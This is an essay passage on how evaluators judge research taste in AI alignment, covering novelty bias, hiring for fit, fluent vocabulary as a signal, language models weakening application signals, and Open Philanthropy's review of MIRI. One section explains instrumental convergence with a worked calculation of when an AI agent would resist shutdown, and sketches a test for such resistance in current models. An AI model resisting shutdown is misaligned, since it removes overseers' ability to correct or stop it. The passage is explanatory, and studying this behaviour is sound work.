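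Specialists' judgment becomes less reliable when a proposal is unfamiliar. They judge a new idea by what has worked on familiar ones, and earlier research on expert judgment found that their performance falls sharply when they do this. They may then mistake a very novel proposal for a poor version of something familiar.

Another possible explanation is that evaluators marked down competitors for money and attention out of self-interest. The researchers looked for several signs of this and found none. Self-interested evaluators should have been especially harsh on the proposals closest to their own work, but scores rose linearly with distance, with no extra penalty for the closest ones. Ambitious juniors or established seniors might have had more to protect, but rank, years since graduation and gender made no detectable difference. If the estimated differences between evaluators follow a bell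 curve, fewer than one in a hundred were more generous to proposals closer to their own work.

The researchers also reasoned that a proposal both close and novel would be the greatest threat to an evaluator's own work, and found no extra penalty for such proposals. This test is less convincing. The estimate was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so they could have missed an effect of a full point in either direction. The scores would also look much the same if almost all scientists were mildly protective of their subject, and more so the closer a proposal came to it. The evidence makes scheming by a few evaluators unlikely, but it is weaker against a motive that most of them share.

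The researchers also had no later results to check the scores against. When they ranked proposals by the score from each one's closest evaluator instead of the average score from all evaluators, proposals moved by 31.8 places on average. They took this, along with some further tests, as a sign that specialists can distinguish between good proposals in ways that others can't. But proposals would move by about 50 places on average between two random rankings of 150, and a single evaluator's scores are noisier than an average of 14, so a large part of the difference is probably noise.

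### Topic distance is not disagreement

Li found that reviewers favor applicants whose work is close to their own, while Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers give such applicants lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because NIH reviewers, whom Li studied, know who the applicants are and discuss applications openly in committee. Without these conditions, reviewers could not favor applicants they like or persuade a committee to support them.

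Like Li, Boudreau and colleagues didn't measure whether evaluators agreed with the applicant. If an applicant proposed to reverse-engineer a language model completely, subject terms would put them very close to an interpretability researcher who has given up on that goal, as Nanda's team did. The two work on the same topic with many of the same methods, but they disagree about whether the project is worth doing. A policy specialist who thinks alignment is extremely hard is distant from applicant B in topic but close in viewpoint, and may welcome B's proof despite being unable to follow it.

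To see roughly how the two effects could combine, suppose that being close in topic lowers a proposal's score by 0.9 points, about what Boudreau and colleagues found, and that agreement raises it by 1.5 points while disagreement lowers it by 1.5, as in the earlier example of a shared worldview. The 1.5 figure is invented.

| Evaluator | Effect of topic | Effect of viewpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
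| Same topic, agrees | −0.9 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Same topic, disagrees | −0.9 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Distant topic, agrees | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Distant topic, disagrees | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The harshest evaluator is a rival on the applicant's own topic, who knows where to look for weak points and wants to find them. With these numbers, close evaluators rate an applicant more favorably on average than a distant evaluator with no opinion does only if more than 80% of them agree with the applicant.

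The findings of Li and of Boudreau and colleagues may differ partly because the two studies measured closeness differently. Li's close reviewers had cited the applicant. Scientists probably cite work they build on more often than work they reject, so most of these reviewers may have been allies. Boudreau and colleagues' close evaluators shared only subject terms, which rivals share too.

If allies and rivals were about equally common in the medical school, their biases would have cancelled out in the average, leaving only the effect of topic. Close evaluators would then have disagreed with one another more than distant ones, but Boudreau and colleagues found no such difference in the spread of scores. That is mild evidence against strong viewpoint bias in this group. It is only weak evidence about alignment, because ideas about a hormone disease may not divide doctors into camps.

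### When novelty is no handicap

Journals seem to treat novelty better than this competition did. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), including Karim Lakhani, who also worked on the medical school experiment, analysed peer review of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list included pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together.

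Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Most of this preference came from editors. Reviewers were about neutral overall, while editors at *Cell* accepted the most novel manuscripts 18.1 points more often than the least novel even when reviewers were equally favorable. Conventional combinations of references usually helped a manuscript more than novelty did, and the most conventional fifth was accepted 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. The manuscripts most likely to be accepted therefore had a few unusual links within a familiar body of literature.

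The main weakness of this study is that it leaves out many rejected manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly had to calculate novelty from published versions, so they excluded rejected manuscripts that they couldn't trace to a later publication. They lost about half of *Cell*'s rejections this way, and kept fewer than one in six of the physics submissions. If novel manuscripts are harder to publish elsewhere after a rejection, many novel failures would be missing, and novelty would look more successful than it was. A smaller group of *Cell* submissions, for which they had the original manuscripts, showed the same preference for novelty, which partly eases this concern.

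Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports on a study of about 700,000 publications in which journals took longer to process the more novel papers. The journals eventually published all of them, so the delay could reflect careful reviewing as easily as resistance.

Teplitskiy and colleagues think a model by Gross and Bergstrom best reconciles the conflicting findings. In this model, unbiased reviewers can prefer novelty in finished work and avoid it in proposals, because an idea can only change people's minds if they doubt it beforehand. Suppose a surprising finding would be worth 10 if true, and a reviewer gives it a 10% chance of being true. A routine finding would be worth 2, and the reviewer gives it an 80% chance. As proposals, their expected values are 1 and 1.6, so the reviewer prefers the routine one. If both projects succeed, the findings are worth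 10 and 2, and the same reviewer prefers the surprising one.

Judging research taste is like reviewing a proposal, so the evidence on proposals is more relevant here than the evidence on journals. In alignment, even reviewing finished work may be like reviewing a proposal, because results rarely settle the field's disputes.

Publication doesn't bring immediate recognition either. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. Novel papers also had more variable citation counts, appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected, and, compared with other papers, drew significantly more citations from other fields but not from their own. A funder who rejected a novel project and checked its citations soon afterwards would therefore often conclude too early that the rejection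 was right. Asking researchers in the project's own field might not correct the mistake.

### How a low score spreads

In Boudreau and colleagues' competition, evaluators never learned what the others thought. Reviewers on most panels do, and one low score may then lead others to lower theirs. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators, 97 proposals and 761 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators scored a proposal, saw a range of made-up scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then change their own score.

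Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. In the second competition, Lane and colleagues also asked for reasons. The merits of the proposal were the subject of 84.6% of comments from evaluators who had seen lower scores, compared with 73.9% after higher scores and 61.7% after similar ones. Evaluators who saw lower scores often went back to look for weaknesses they had missed, while some of the others just said they stood by their judgment.

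The gap between the 0.76-point drop after seeing lower scores and the 0.45-point rise after seeing higher ones is probably overstated, because evaluators who start near the top of the scale can mostly see only lower scores, and those near the bottom only higher ones. Among middling scores, where either could happen, the drop was 0.63 and the rise 0.56. That gap is small enough to be chance, although it widened again when the researchers compared each evaluator with themselves. One exchange of scores also has only a modest effect. If two reviewers give 7 and 3 and then see each other's scores, the average would fall from 5 to about 4.85 using the full-scale figures, or to 4.97 using those for middling scores.

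The main analysis doesn't separate novel proposals from ordinary ones, so it can't show that novelty makes a proposal more vulnerable. Novel proposals would be more vulnerable if they divided reviewers more, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) suggest in *Choose Your Moments*. They argue that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that fund by average score turn them down. But in two other studies, reviewers who disliked a novel idea tended to agree with each other. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel manuscripts.

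### A proposal that nobody recognises

An evaluator may find an alignment proposal unfamiliar because it is novel or because it is far from the evaluator's own field, and these studies distinguish the two. Applicant B's proof is unfamiliar to most people who run experiments, but agent foundations has its own literature and specialists, so the proposal is distant from most evaluators without being especially novel. The medical results suggest that distant evaluators would be slightly generous to B and that the few theorists would be severe. The generosity may not carry over, however, because a surgeon probably has no opinion on whether hormone research is worthwhile, while many people who run alignment experiments have firm opinions about the value of theory.

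The novelty result matters more for a proposal that combines ideas no one in the field has put together, because every evaluator is then distant from it and nobody can explain it to the others. In the 2016 model that estimates both effects at once, high novelty lowers a proposal's score by 2.8 points and having a very distant evaluator raises it by about 1.5, which leaves it 1.3 points below an ordinary proposal read by a specialist. The novelty estimate depends heavily on the controls, so the true difference could be close to zero.

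If evaluators do penalise novelty, a larger panel won't remove the penalty, because its members would share the bias. Hiding applicants' names won't either, since these evaluators didn't see the names. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators about the limits of their judgment or showing them a measure of each proposal's novelty, and some funders have turned to lotteries. If Gross and Bergstrom are right, pilot results should also help, because applicants can use them to persuade doubters. But a funder who relies on pilots will favour applicants like A, who can test part of the idea on a small model this month, over applicants like B, who can't.

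Some penalty for novelty may be correct. Boudreau and colleagues cite work on patents by Lee Fleming, who found that unusual combinations of technology succeeded less on average but varied more and produced more of the breakthroughs. Suppose the value of projects is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary projects, and a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for novel ones. An evaluator estimating expected value should give the novel project the lower score. But the novel project has about a 4% chance of being worth more than 8, compared with roughly 0.1% for the ordinary one. A funder who hopes for a few large successes should therefore prefer it, unless the worst novel projects could do serious harm, as some alignment projects might.

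## Fit and fluent vocabulary as signs of taste

Evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' competition had about six anonymous pages to judge. Alignment mentors and employers usually learn more about an applicant, from an interview, a CV and the way the person writes. Some of what they learn, such as whether the applicant would fit in or uses the field's vocabulary, has little to do with research taste. They may still mistake these qualities for good judgment because the good researchers they already know fit in and use that vocabulary.

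### Hiring for fit at elite firms

Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, studied how leading American investment banks, law firms and management consultancies chose junior professionals. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and asked them about recent candidates and made-up CVs. She also spent nine months as an unpaid intern in one firm's recruiting department. She couldn't sit in on interviews there, but she talked to the interviewers afterwards and watched the group decide whom to hire.

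The firms told interviewers to rate "fit" along with technical and communication skills. In practice, fit meant resembling the existing staff in hobbies, background and manner. When Rivera asked evaluators to rank their criteria for interviews, 30 of 40 in law put fit first, as did 26 of 40 in banking and 16 of 40 in consulting. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", judging whether they would enjoy being stuck in an airport with the candidate. A manager at a "scrappy" law firm turned down one made-up candidate because he rowed and played lacrosse and squash, while a manager at a more patrician bank chose him because of his lacrosse.

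Shared culture raised ratings partly because the firms asked for it, and 117 of the 120 evaluators used it this way. It also changed how they read a candidate's qualifications. A banker who had been to Yale knew that one of its degrees was harder than it sounded, and so gave proper credit for the grades. That knowledge was useful, but evaluators also treated their own history as the model of a good candidate. Former athletes prized college sport, and people with poor grades thought grades mattered little. A consulting director said that interviewers who were quick at mathematics and those who reached answers by intuition each wanted to hire people like themselves.

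Enthusiasm also mattered, because a candidate usually needed someone to argue for them when the group met. Evaluators told Rivera that similarity was one of the most powerful reasons to do so. One banker admitted that when he was getting on well with a candidate, he sometimes skipped the numerical questions because he didn't want to see the person flounder. He could then report that the interview had gone well. This is worse than marking answers generously, because he never collects the evidence that could have corrected his impression.

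Technical questions seemed to reduce interviewers' reliance on fit. Consultants, whose interviews included a business problem that candidates had to solve aloud, were the least likely of the three groups to rank fit first, even though they do the most teamwork. With only three industries to compare, other differences between them could explain the pattern. Even with the business problem, one manager passed a candidate with a weak solution on to the next round after writing that he would "quickly become everyone's best friend".

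### How far this applies to research jobs

Rivera's evidence comes mostly from what evaluators said about their own decisions, and she observed only one firm's deliberations. She didn't measure whether people hired for fit did the job better or worse.

The firms could also give weight to fit because they recruited from elite universities, screened CVs before the interview, and trained new staff intensively. Evaluators often described the work as "not rocket science". An employer hiring researchers to find good problems can't assume that any clever graduate will do. Coding tests and papers should also leave alignment employers less room than law firms have to choose on personal chemistry. But those tests mostly measure execution, and an interviewer who has no test for taste may rely on an impression.

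Rivera's interviewers mostly compared hobbies and manner, which they didn't think made anyone more productive, whereas shared opinions about AI seem relevant to an alignment job. In experiments, political agreement raised people's ratings of an adviser's skill at sorting shapes. This suggests that the bias toward people who share one's views doesn't require those views to be relevant, though apparent relevance makes the bias easier to defend.

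### What fit means in alignment

Nobody seems to have studied alignment employers the way Rivera studied banks, so any description of fit in the field is partly guesswork. Fit probably depends more on shared ideas than on shared hobbies such as squash. A candidate fits if they worry about an AI catastrophe, have read the same essays and forum posts as the interviewer, and approach problems in the same way, for example by first asking how a system might deceive its overseers.

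Social similarity may matter as well, because the field draws on a narrow group of people. Much of its early money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that in Berg and colleagues' poll of alignment researchers, men outnumbered women almost nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative.

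An organisation has good reasons to want people who care about its mission. Alignment researchers make many choices that no manager sees, such as which odd result to follow up and which check to skip before a deadline. Someone who mainly wants publications will sometimes skip the check that matters for safety and run the one that makes a better paper. Caring about the mission may also keep a researcher at a nonprofit when an AI company offers more money. Rivera cites Jennifer Chatman's research on matching people to employers by work values, such as a preference for collaboration, and notes that such matching can improve satisfaction, performance and retention. Rivera distinguishes this from the fit that the firms she studied looked for, which concerned how people spent their free time.

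Employers who say they hire for shared concern about catastrophic risk can mean different things. In Field's survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views. An employer who asks whether candidates take catastrophic risk seriously would accept those people, but one who asks whether candidates think the danger is as great as the employer does would turn them away.

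Zoe Cremer made a similar complaint about effective altruism in 2020, after five years in the movement. She argued that people there often called a person or organisation "value-aligned" without clearly defining the term. It could mean supporting the movement, sharing its worldview, or working on whatever is most important. She thought that in practice it meant sharing enough of the group's beliefs and habits, including its methods and diet, and so selected people who think alike. She accepted that such people work together quickly and with little friction, but feared they would miss the same mistakes. Members could disagree about details, but a more basic objection could make someone seem not to belong.

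Cremer relied mainly on her own experience and asked for better data. A later essay, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, supports her reading. It argues that members rarely use the term to mean only dedication to doing the most good, and usually mean accepting a particular set of philosophical, political and methodological views. Both accounts are critics' opinions, and neither measures how often anyone lost a job or a grant for not being considered value-aligned.

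The surveys offer some indirect support, because people in these communities often misjudge what their peers think. Alignment researchers wrongly predicted that their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years and saw safety work and work on AI capabilities as incompatible. Effective altruists overestimated how highly their community valued intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. An interviewer who asks whether a candidate "gets it" may therefore be comparing them with views that most of the field doesn't hold. AE Studio collected these answers in 2024, and opinions about timelines in particular have probably changed since.

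I think the case for wanting commitment is strong, and so is Cremer's objection to leaving it undefined. An employer who needs people to report awkward results, or to give up a publication for safety reasons, can ask candidates for examples of when they have done so. Their answers don't depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Why vocabulary can be informative

Alignment has a large technical vocabulary, much of which comes from online essays. "Instrumental convergence", for example, is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A term like this saves time when everyone in a discussion knows it. An applicant who uses it correctly has probably read some of the earlier work.

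Whether fluent vocabulary indicates good judgment depends on who finds it easy to learn. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) builds on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, in which a costly signal is informative because capable people find it easier to send. Anyone could improve their chances by sending it, but only capable people find it worth the effort.

Suppose a fellowship is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant, and an applicant must sound fluent to get it. A person with good judgment finds the arguments easy to follow, so learning the vocabulary takes them 4 units. A person with poor judgment needs 12. Only the person with good judgment will bother, so a mentor can safely infer taste from fluency. Now suppose an introductory course explains the terms in a few weeks and lowers the effort to 2 and 5 units. Both people will take the course, and fluency will no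 longer distinguish them.

How hard it is to learn the field's vocabulary also depends on background. Someone who shares a house with alignment researchers picks it up with little effort, whether or not they have good judgment. A statistician in another country may not know which essays to read, or that they exist. Fluency therefore mostly reflects time spent around the field.

The next table puts invented numbers on this. As in the earlier example about agreement, 30% of the candidates in each group are good.

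| Group | Good candidates who are fluent | Weak candidates who are fluent | Chance of being good if fluent | Chance of being good if not fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the field, before courses | 80% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Near the field, after courses | 95% | 85% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| From another discipline | 20% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Once courses are available, fluency barely raises the odds that someone is good. Course graduates who still don't know the terms remain bad prospects, but there are few of them. For people from another discipline, a lack of vocabulary means almost nothing. A mentor who judges them by the standard for people near the field makes a serious mistake, putting their chance of being good at 0.13 when it is 0.28.

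### The idea without the word

Many AI researchers don't know alignment's vocabulary. In Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence (70% among academics), and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. For "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term. These gaps are more about particular terms than the subject itself. In an older survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), only 3% said they were not at all familiar with AI safety, which the survey defined broadly.

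Yet 51% of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" but accepted something close to its conclusion. They may not have understood the argument, since agreeing with a survey statement is much easier than working out why it might be true. Still, an evaluator can't infer from a missing term that an applicant has never considered the idea.

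Familiarity with the terms also correlated with particular opinions. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29% versus 41%), and somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

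Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not having read the research. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a mentor who rewards vocabulary will to some extent be favouring applicants who worry about AI. If the mentor also gives credit for agreeing that alignment is hard, the applicant gets credit twice for the same reading.

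The safety researchers in Field's survey were, in turn, slightly less familiar than the other respondents with standard machine learning concepts, though there were only about ten of them. A professor of statistics might find their vocabulary limited and judge them just as unfairly.

### What AI did to cover letters

Courses reduced the effort needed to sound fluent, and language models have nearly eliminated it. The best evidence of the effects of this change comes from Freelancer, an online marketplace where workers bid for short jobs and send a brief proposal with each bid.

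Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria. Five concerned whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four were more generic, such as listing the right skills and writing in clear English with a professional tone. A proposal scored zero on the first five criteria if the worker had copied nearly all of it from one of their own earlier proposals.

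Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully once hired, so employers were right to pay attention to the proposals. Even then, the generic points alone had no clear value to employers. Correct terminology in an alignment application resembles those generic points, while an explanation of what could go wrong with the proposed experiment resembles the other five.

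In applications from after March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Scores also varied more by then, so the value of each extra point fell by nearly two-thirds. When workers used the platform's own AI tool, the proposals they spent longer writing scored lower. A high score no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers in this simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These numbers come from a model that was fitted to data from before ChatGPT and infers workers' ability from their bids and effort. They don't measure what happened in the real market, where proposals still carry some information.

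Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers did instead. They used about eight months of data from the same platform, which gave an AI writing tool to workers on certain paid plans in April 2023. Using the tool made letters match the job post much more closely, especially for workers who had previously tailored theirs least. The link between a well-matched letter and a callback weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the platform strengthened by 22%.

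Cui and colleagues warn that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers. It may also have left employers relying on weaker evidence of ability. In Galdin and Silbert's model, what employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, but they had only a few months of data after the platform launched its tool. GPT-4 had also come out a month earlier, which makes the tool's effect harder to isolate.

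Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran an experiment closer to grantmaking, on hiring and investment in start-ups. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, they argue that applications and pitches are informative insofar as they take knowledge and effort that people have in different amounts. The journal version reports that giving applicants and entrepreneurs ChatGPT made employers and investors 4–9% less accurate at screening them. But accuracy improved for those from countries where English isn't the main language. One plausible reason is that ChatGPT fixed clumsy English that had been hiding differences in quality.

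Alignment vocabulary probably works the same way. A weak applicant can ask a model to rewrite a vague idea in the style of the Alignment Forum, and a good physicist can use the same model to find out what alignment researchers call an idea she has been thinking about. Fluency is then weaker evidence about both of them, which makes judgments of people near the field worse but may improve judgments of outsiders. Workers typically spent less than a minute on a Freelancer proposal, so a long grant application might have remained a more useful signal. But the tools in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models write far better. A 2026 model generated all the proposals in TASTE, and experienced researchers could discuss them seriously for an hour.

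If alignment evaluators react as the employers on Freelancer did, they will give less weight to an applicant's writing and more to the applicant's record, references and interview. But newcomers have little record, references often come from people who share the applicant's views, and Rivera's evaluators relied most on themselves as the standard in unstructured interviews. A funder who stops trusting the writing could therefore end up with more homophily.

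### One idea in two vocabularies

An interviewer can still find out whether applicants understand what they wrote by asking about the idea. Suppose one applicant writes that, by instrumental convergence, a sufficiently capable misaligned agent will resist shutdown. Another, an economist, writes that a manager who wants almost any long-run outcome will fight dismissal, because staying in the job leaves more ways to achieve that outcome. The economist may sound naive about AI to an alignment researcher, but both applicants are making nearly the same argument.

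Both should be able to explain a small calculation. Suppose achieving its goal is worth 10 to an agent. If the agent keeps running, the chance that the goal is achieved is 0.9. If someone switches it off, others may still finish the job, with a chance of 0.3. Avoiding shutdown is then worth (0.9 − 0.3) × 10 = 6 to the agent, so it will resist if the downside of resisting is 1. But if others would finish the job with a chance of 0.85, avoiding shutdown is worth only 0.5, and the agent has no reason to resist. The argument therefore depends on how much shutdown lowers the chance of achieving the goal, and on how large the downside of resisting is.

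An interviewer can ask either applicant when the prediction would fail. Someone who understands the argument will mention one of those two quantities, or a goal that is already complete. Someone who has only learned the phrase will tend to repeat that it holds for almost any goal. The interviewer could also ask the first applicant why the sentence includes the word "misaligned". The argument doesn't need that word, because a system with excellent goals also achieves less of them when it is off. The economist should have to say which features of human managers the argument depends on. If it depends on a salary or a fear of humiliation, it is only an analogy.

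Both can also say how they would test the idea on a current model. A good test would vary whether shutdown prevents the model from finishing its task, and check whether the model resists more when it does. A model that resists equally in both cases may be doing so for another reason, such as imitating stories about AI in its training text.

The interviewer should ask these questions in plain words, because an economist can stumble over the term "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) and still understand the idea. The interviewer should also ask follow-up questions, since applicants can use a language model to prepare for the obvious ones. The economist may still not know objections that alignment researchers have discussed for years. A mentor should take that gap into account, but a few weeks of reading would fill it.

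## Scoring how well someone works apart from what they believe

An interviewer who has heard the economist explain shutdown in plain words still has to decide how much the economist's other beliefs about AI should count. One answer is to score a proposal in three parts. The evaluator rates execution quality, meaning how well the applicant would carry out the agenda if its assumptions were true, then estimates the probability that they are true and how valuable success would be if they are. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score for the project.

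Applicants A and B were equally skilled in the earlier examples. Suppose now that evaluators, whatever their views, give A's experiment on hidden behaviour 5 out of 10 for execution and B's proof 9. They also think the two projects would be equally valuable if their assumptions held, so that value doesn't affect the comparison.

| Evaluator | Probability of A's assumptions | Probability of B's assumptions | A's score | B's score |
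|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts experiments | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Trusts theory | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Leans towards experiments | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

All three evaluators think B would do the better work. The one who trusts experiments would fund A and the one who trusts theory would fund B, but only because they disagree about AI. If the first had written down only the overall scores, 4.0 for A and 1.8 for B, they might later remember A as the stronger researcher. The evaluator who leans towards experiments still prefers B, because A scores higher overall only when the evaluator thinks A's assumptions are more than 1.8 times as likely as B's.

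The multiplication is crude because it treats a 9 as worth 1.8 times a 5, which few raters intend, and treats a project as worthless if its assumptions fail. B's proof might clarify what accepting correction means even if no real system satisfies the premises. If it would keep a fifth of its value in that case, the evaluator who trusts experiments should score it 9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 3.2 instead of 1.8.

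Writing down separate numbers also doesn't make them independent. An evaluator who doubts theory could mark down B's execution without noticing, much as Mahoney's reviewers marked down methods that led to unwelcome results, and the doubt would then count twice. If the evaluator who leans towards experiments gave B's execution 7 instead of 9, B's score would fall to 2.8 and A would score higher.

### How Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI

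Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, tried something close to this in 2016 when it assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did mathematical work on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that few people had the right background to judge the work, which often fell outside any academic subfield.

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth concerned how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up four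 of the papers, with two advisers on each. MIRI presented the remaining result, logical induction, in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's agenda might matter.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), includes the email that set out the questions for reviewers. The outside reviewers were asked to judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning, but not whether they reduced AI risk. The advisers were asked how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merit, and then to what extent further work of this kind would help with AI risk.

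The advisers' answers appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The advisers answered questions about whether the obstacle MIRI wanted to remove was real, how much the paper would help if it was, and its overall promise. These are nearly the three ratings above, in words instead of numbers.

| Paper | Is the obstacle real? | Help if it is real | Overall promise |
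|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, one adviser | Sceptical | A meaningful step forward | Fairly typical |
| The same paper, another adviser | Probably not | Advances a natural approach | Less promising than usual |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Possible but not very likely | Not much | Ordinary or slightly worse |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Not especially important for safety | Very little | Ordinary or worse |

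Both advisers doubted the agenda behind the reflection paper but respected the work, so people can judge the two separately. That paper's outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The advisers were unimpressed by the other two papers, even after granting MIRI's assumptions. An outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. All three papers belonged to one agenda but got very different marks for execution, which suggests that the marks didn't simply reflect dislike of the agenda.

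Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other directions. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced far more capable systems, which strengthens this doubt but has no bearing on MIRI's claim that such systems will be hard to make safe.

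Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and instead gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It had further reservations about MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia, lack of hands-on machine learning experience and undiplomatic way of communicating. The points in MIRI's favour included its early writing on the alignment problem, the diversity of approaches it added to the field, and the funder's doubts about its own assessment. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Although MIRI's views on research counted against it, Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's agreement with the funder's values, particularly on effective altruism, as another point in its favour.

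### What changed in 2017

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was meant to cover half of MIRI's budget and depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for the large grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, whom at least one of its close advisers rated as outstanding. By then it had also made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It was still sceptical of the research because of its advisers' views. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years and saw the pros and cons much as before.

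The annual grant therefore rose two and a half times while the funder's opinion of the agenda moved much less. The funder's evidence about execution had improved most. This is how separate ratings ought to work, but one enthusiastic review is fragile evidence, because the more people a funder asks, the more likely it is to get one. If each of five reviewers had an independent 20% chance of loving mediocre work, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them would love it.

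### Whether the dispute was about execution

MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable. Soares agreed with nearly all of the review that estimated the work would take a graduate student a day or two, and he accepted that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone. MIRI found the two papers interesting because their simplest methods didn't combine, and its attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

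He traced most of the difference in priorities that remained after the reviews to two other questions, both about the agenda. MIRI was more pessimistic about making smarter-than-human systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI comes first. On execution, the two sides largely agreed about the individual papers but not about what the papers amounted to as a whole.

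Soares had expected this split. Before the reviews, he gave a 50% chance that an adviser would call the reflection paper good progress on MIRI's own terms, and a 15% chance that they would call it good for reducing AI risk. For *Inductive Coherence*, he gave 45% and 20%. He was roughly right about the reflection paper and too hopeful about *Inductive Coherence*.

Some advisers struggled with the conditional questions because they didn't know which assumptions to make. One left blank the question of how MIRI connected *Inductive Coherence* to AI risk, and another had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. Applicants should therefore write down their assumptions before anyone tries to judge the work as if those assumptions were true.

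What counts as good execution can also depend on worldview. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote before the reviews that the ideas that make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, which newcomers will think they could have come up with themselves. He thinks difficult mathematics mostly shows that researchers are still confused. If he is right, it is a mistake to judge a result by how hard it was to get. But his view also makes MIRI hard to assess, because reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress.

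### Signs that depend less on worldview

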